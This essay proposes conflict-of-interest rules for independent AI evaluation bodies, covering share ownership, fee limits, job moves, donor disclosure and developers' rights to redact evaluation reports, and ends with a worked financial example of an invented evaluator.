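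In another version of the study's summary, Vannutelli reports that the effects grew with auditors' expertise. A fund for AI evaluation should therefore draw lots only among evaluators that have shown they can run the tests in question. If only two can test a model's ability to help make biological weapons, a draw between them offers little randomness, and the fund would do better to spend some of its money on training a third. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their proposed fund for training and new entrants.

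## Writing conflict-of-interest rules for an AI evaluation body

An AI evaluation body has to write most of its own conflict-of-interest rules. The laws and codes in place in December 2026 call for independent evaluators, but few specify which shares, fees or past jobs would make an evaluator dependent.

### What the laws and codes require

The nearest deadline is in a voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The announced terms do not define independence, so a company could probably hire a consultancy that also sells that company's models.

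Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the American laws and bills on independent verification organisations (IVOs) as they stood in October 2026. The table includes the most important of these, along with the accord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and AEF-1, a standard evaluators wrote for themselves.

| Rule | Status | What it requires on independence |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | No definition |
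| California SB 813 | Law; developers need not use an IVO | IVOs must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; large developers need a yearly audit from 2028 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress; very large developers would need an assessment every six months | The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs |
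| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | The developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator |

Illinois has the strongest of these rules, because large developers will have to obey it, but its wording is awkward. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes another part of the same law, under which each large developer must "annually retain a third party" to do the audit. The developer will presumably pay the auditor it hires, so "financially independent" can't mean taking no money from the developer. Before the first audits in 2028, someone will have to decide how much an auditor can take and still count as independent.

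The EU's wording is just as open to interpretation. Its AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, and published a report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

AEF-1 is much more specific. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used it. Bak-Coleman tested its checklist with an invented evaluator whose sister runs the developer, whose father invests in the developer and also funds the evaluator, and who is negotiating a job with the developer. He concluded that no specific question on the list would reveal any of these conflicts. AEF-1 has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which would arguably cover them all. But people forget interests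 that nobody asks about, and a checklist is supposed to prevent that.

A body could therefore adopt AEF-1 as a minimum and add clauses of its own.

### Shares owned by staff and their families

Under AEF-1, people must withdraw from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Kalkar and colleagues endorse this rule. Its main advantage over a ban on owning shares is that it makes hiring easier. Someone who leaves a developer to become an evaluator may own shares they can't yet sell, and under this rule, the body can still hire them and assign them other work.

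Recusal works less well in a small body, where losing one of five evaluators could stop a project. It also doesn't deal with shares in a rival, which might rise after a bad report on the company under review. A ban on owning shares is better for anyone who chooses tests, writes findings or supervises people who do. It should cover every company that builds advanced models and exempt broad investment funds. New staff could have six months to sell, and would not evaluate any of those companies until they had.

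Shares owned by a spouse or a dependent child should count as the employee's own. The body can't reasonably make an employee's brother sell his shares, and the employee may not know about them. But it can require staff to declare any close relative who they know works for a developer or owns a large stake in one, and bar those staff from leading an evaluation of that developer. In Bak-Coleman's example, the evaluator got rid of his shares by giving them to his sister, so the clause should also require employees who give up shares to sell them to a stranger or donate them to an unrelated charity.

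### The body's own investments and spin-offs

AEF-1 does not explicitly bar one developer from controlling another's evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that the evaluator would only have to disclose the competitor's stake. He contrasts this with the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as a conflict. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote.

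An evaluator can't recuse itself from its own evaluations, so it needs a limit on who owns it. It could bar any developer from owning 5% or more of it or appointing a director, and disclose any smaller holding. This rule would permit Anthropic's small reported stake in Goodfire, as long as Goodfire disclosed it.

The clause on the evaluator's own money can be stricter, because the evaluator can keep its reserves in a broad fund. It should own no shares in developers or in firms that sell to them.

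Rules are harder to write for evaluators that sell products. Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) on a website that also advertises its monitoring tool, Watcher. An evaluator with such a tool could gain by reporting that a developer monitors its AI agents badly. There is no sign that Apollo has done this. Selling tools also spreads good methods and brings in money from customers other than developers. A sensible compromise would let an evaluator sell its tools to anyone except the developers it evaluates. If it turns a tool into a separate company, it should give up its shares in that company within a year and let another evaluator judge any safeguard that depends on the tool.

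### Income from one developer

An evaluator can refuse all fees from developers, as METR does, or accept them up to a limit. Refusing them is the cleanest rule and the easiest to check, but it makes the evaluator rely on donors.

A very low limit on income from each developer also makes an evaluator depend on donors. Suppose five developers are willing to pay for evaluations. With a 10% limit, they could supply at most half of an evaluator's income, and with a 15% limit, three-quarters. If only three hire the evaluator, these maximums fall to 30% and 45%. Donors would have to provide the rest, and some donors own shares in developers.

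A limit of 15% is reasonable. It would be averaged over three years and would count free use of models at its normal price. It is at the lower end of the limits other professions use, and an evaluator with several clients could meet it. A new body might have only one client, so it could have two years to comply if an outsider reviews its reports in the meantime.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have funding they can count on even after unflattering findings. A two-year contract with fees paid in advance would help, because the developer couldn't cancel the next instalment. The developer could still deny access to its next model, and Bak-Coleman doubts that AEF-1 can deal with this threat, so the contract should also guarantee access for the same two years. This guarantee would only postpone the problem until the contract ended, but by then the evaluator would have published several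 reports.

### Consulting and resale

Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars auditors from selling certain services to their clients. An evaluator that is also paid to fix weaknesses has a reason to find them, and it later has to judge its own repairs.

The counterargument is that the evaluators who found a weakness know it best, and a developer shouldn't have to hire a second team to rediscover it. The clause can allow for this by distinguishing recommendations from repairs. Evaluators may say in the report what is wrong, what might fix it and what evidence would show that the fix had worked. They may also test the model again, but they may not charge for designing or installing the fix.

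The rules should cover resale separately, because a firm can sell a developer's products without advising the developer. The body and its parent company should earn nothing from selling, installing or recommending the models the body evaluates. This would exclude Accenture, though the body could still interview Accenture's consultants about how businesses use Claude.

### Job moves

AEF-1's checklist covers staff who work for a developer or its direct competitor at the same time as they evaluate it. It therefore leaves out the previous month's job and the next month's. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

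- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was correct.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- A former consultant to OpenAI, whom OpenAI had credited in its report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of that model.

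Bak-Coleman seems to have learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. But disclosure was not enough, because someone hoping for a job offer has an unusually direct reason to please the company. Staff who are approached by a developer about a job should report it the same day and stop evaluating that developer until a year after the talks end.

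Past jobs are less worrying if the person has kept no shares. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and an evaluation body could require disclosure for the same period. A ban on evaluating a former employer can be shorter, perhaps one year, because a longer one would exclude people who know where a developer's problems are likely to be.

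An evaluation body will find it difficult to control where its staff work next. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but California, home to several leading developers, largely refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from changing employers. The American audit rule avoids this problem by making the audit firm give up the client instead. Copying that rule could backfire in AI, because a developer that disliked its evaluator could get rid of it by hiring its lead researcher. A safer rule would have someone else check the departing employee's last year of work on that developer and publish the result.

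### Donors' holdings

Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret, but this is easy to fix. The rules could require any donor who supplies more than 5% of a body's income to state whether they own shares in a developer and roughly how much of their wealth those shares represent. The body would publish the answer next to the size of the gift.

A stricter clause would refuse money from anyone with a large stake. This would spare the evaluator some embarrassing questions but exclude many of the people who care enough about AI risk to pay for evaluations. Some donors will object even to disclosure, since wealthy people often prefer not to discuss their investments. The body can offer to publish a range instead of an exact figure, such as "between 10% and 25% of the endowment".

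A donor's grant terms probably matter more than its investments. A donor who has paid for three years in advance can do little about an unwelcome report in the first year. Donors also should not choose which developers the body evaluates or see drafts of its reports, and the body should decline money that comes with either condition.

### The right to publish

Clauses on shares and fees are of little use if the developer decides what the evaluator can publish. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

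Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could still state its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR's right to mention the redactions was valuable because, without it, readers might have assumed that the thin evidence they saw was all there was. The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

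Readers can't judge who was right about the threshold. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. A second expert's reading would be especially useful in such a case, but nobody outside the two organisations can provide one.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because the world could become less safe if rivals learned from an evaluation how to build stronger models faster. But a right to redact any non-public information is too broad, because it covers nearly everything embedded evaluators learn. Developers also have less worthy reasons to hide things, and readers can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

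OpenAI has similar rights over its four embedded assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A delay can do as much harm as a redaction when a developer replaces its models so often.

The proposals from evaluators and researchers are narrower. The AI Evaluator Forum would limit redaction to a fixed period and to five critical interests: intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator and have it say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. A clause that combines these ideas might read:

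> The developer has 14 days to request redactions. For each one, it must name the trade secret, customer data or personal information that the redaction would protect, or the security risk that it would reduce. The developer may not redact a conclusion. The evaluator will mark every redaction, say whether it removes important evidence and describe that evidence as fully as is safe. The developer's board will receive the complete report. Each redaction expires after 12 months unless the developer gives a new reason for it.

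Developers will want the final say over their trade secrets, and evaluators will resist. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to a neutral arbitrator, who could also handle disputes over redactions. A longer delay is justified only when criminals could exploit a flaw before the developer repairs it, and even then the limit should be 90 days.

Someone besides the developer should see the complete report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should see it in some cases, and Kalkar and colleagues would give it to the body that approves IVOs. Until such a body exists, a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms could read the complete report and state publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

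### Penalties

A body with no regulator above it has to punish itself, which it will be reluctant to do. The penalties should therefore be automatic and mostly public. If someone fails to declare an interest, they leave the project, another person repeats their part of the work, and the body adds a correction to the report. If they hid the interest deliberately, they lose their job. If the body exceeds its limit on income from one developer, it takes no new work from that developer until it is back below the limit.

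Under a plan by Kalkar and colleagues, the outside authority that approves IVOs would check a sample of their evaluations, some chosen at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had complained. An IVO would have to correct minor faults by a deadline and repeat unsupported work at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments and could lose its approval. Ohio's proposed law would likewise let the state revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence.

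A draft bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Evaluators need protection from developers who sue over bad reviews. But the bill would also protect IVOs that handle conflicts of interest carelessly, so the main deterrent to carelessness would have to be the threat of losing a licence.

Developers might also misuse the rules by accusing an evaluator of a conflict just before the body publishes a report. The body should investigate any accusation that comes with evidence, but it should delay the report only if the evidence is strong. Otherwise, it can publish on time and note the dispute.

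### Whether strict rules would leave enough evaluators

The most serious objection to these clauses is that too few qualified people could meet them. Thousands of accountants can audit a bank, but few people can test an advanced AI model, and many of them have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or live with someone who does. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They quote other researchers who warn of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share friends and ideas about risk.

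The early embedded assessments show how few assessors are available. Charnock and colleagues report that the first, at Anthropic in March 2026, consisted of one METR employee working for three weeks. They want continuous assessments of at least three areas at every leading developer, with detailed public reports at least quarterly, which would take far more people.

How much the rules would shrink the pool depends on which ties people can give up. Suppose 60 people have the right skills to evaluate one developer. Of these, 30% own shares in it or a rival, 15% worked for it in the past year, 10% have a close relative there, and 10% are discussing a job with it. If these ties are independent, only about 29 people have none of them. But shareholders can sell, and people can turn down job talks. If they all did, about 46 people would be available. The rest would still be excluded by past jobs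 or relatives, but many of them could evaluate a different developer.

The objection is therefore weak against a ban on shares, which costs people money but doesn't reduce expertise. It is much stronger against long cooling-off periods and low limits on fees, because evaluators can't change where they have worked or increase the number of developers. These two rules should be the most flexible.

An expert's role also matters. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists three purposes for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method and supplementing the developer's expertise. An expert who confirms a claim is judging it and needs to be independent, but an expert with known ties can still usefully explain how a virus spreads or how a training system works. This suggests stricter rules for lead evaluators than for specialists.

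| Tie to the developer | Lead evaluator, or anyone who writes findings | Specialist adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in it or a rival | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Worked for it in the past year | Not allowed | Allowed if the report says so |
| Close relative works there | Not allowed | Allowed if the report says so |
| Is discussing a job there | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The specialist would answer questions in writing and would not see the draft conclusions. A lead evaluator who does not understand the subject may simply accept the answers, so a second specialist should check any answer on which the verdict depends.

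Other compromises apply to whole organisations. Both Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators form consortia or hire subcontractors when no single organisation has all the necessary skills. An organisation without significant ties could lead and take responsibility for the result, while a firm with ties supplies a laboratory or a few specialists. Kalkar and colleagues would also require less paperwork from small evaluators, which could document their methods and declare their conflicts without employing a compliance team.

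Evaluators have an interest in this argument too. Contributors to Brundage and colleagues' proposals for auditing included staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Epoch AI, AIUC and UL Solutions, all of which could gain or lose from the rules. An organisation that would rather not change can use a shortage of experts as an excuse. Any exemption should therefore have an end date, and the body should have to show that it looked for someone without the conflict.

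### Applying the clauses to the invented evaluator

The hypothetical evaluator with a cash income of $20 million would have to act on all five of its ties before reporting on developer A's model.

| Tie | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two lead evaluators' shares in A, $500,000 each | Sell before anyone chooses the tests | Perhaps $75,000 each in tax |
| 2% of a start-up that sells to A, worth $4 million | Sell within a year; use an outside reviewer until then | $1.2 million if the buyer demands a 30% discount, plus the reviewer's fee |
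| A's fees of $3 million a year | Reduce to $2 million | $1 million a year |
| A's free model use, worth $1 million a year | Keep, count towards the limit and disclose | None |
| Foundation's grant of $8 million a year | Keep, separate from the work and disclose | Some risk of losing the grant |

The two lead evaluators' shares in A are the smallest financial tie but the most urgent. The tax estimate assumes that half of each holding is profit, taxed at 30%, and they would owe tax whenever they sold. If one of them refuses to sell, the evaluation body needs a new lead for this project. Moving that person to a rival's model would not remove the conflict, because a harsh report on the rival could raise the value of A's shares.

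The start-up holding will take longer to sell. Even at a 30% discount, the sale would bring in $2.8 million in cash. Until a buyer appears, a reviewer with no tie to A or the start-up should check the conclusions, at a cost of perhaps $50,000 a report.

Reducing the fee lowers A's support, including free use, from 19% of the total to the 15% limit ($3 million out of $20 million). If the evaluator kept the whole fee, it would have to raise another $5.7 million or so a year from other sources to stay within the limit, which is much harder. It should do less work for the smaller fee rather than discount the same work, and A should hire someone else for the rest. The cash from the start-up would replace the lost $1 million for nearly three years.

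The evaluator can't refuse the foundation's grant, which would make up 42% of its remaining cash income. It can ask for three years' money in advance, keep drafts away from the foundation and disclose that a fifth of the foundation's endowment is in A's shares. These steps make the grant safer, but support from A and the foundation together would fall only from 57% of the total to 55%, so the evaluator still needs other donors.

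If the foundation refuses to let anyone disclose its shares, the evaluator would have to give up either the grant or the evaluation of A. It should pass A's model to another evaluator, losing $2 million a year in fees but keeping the $8 million grant.
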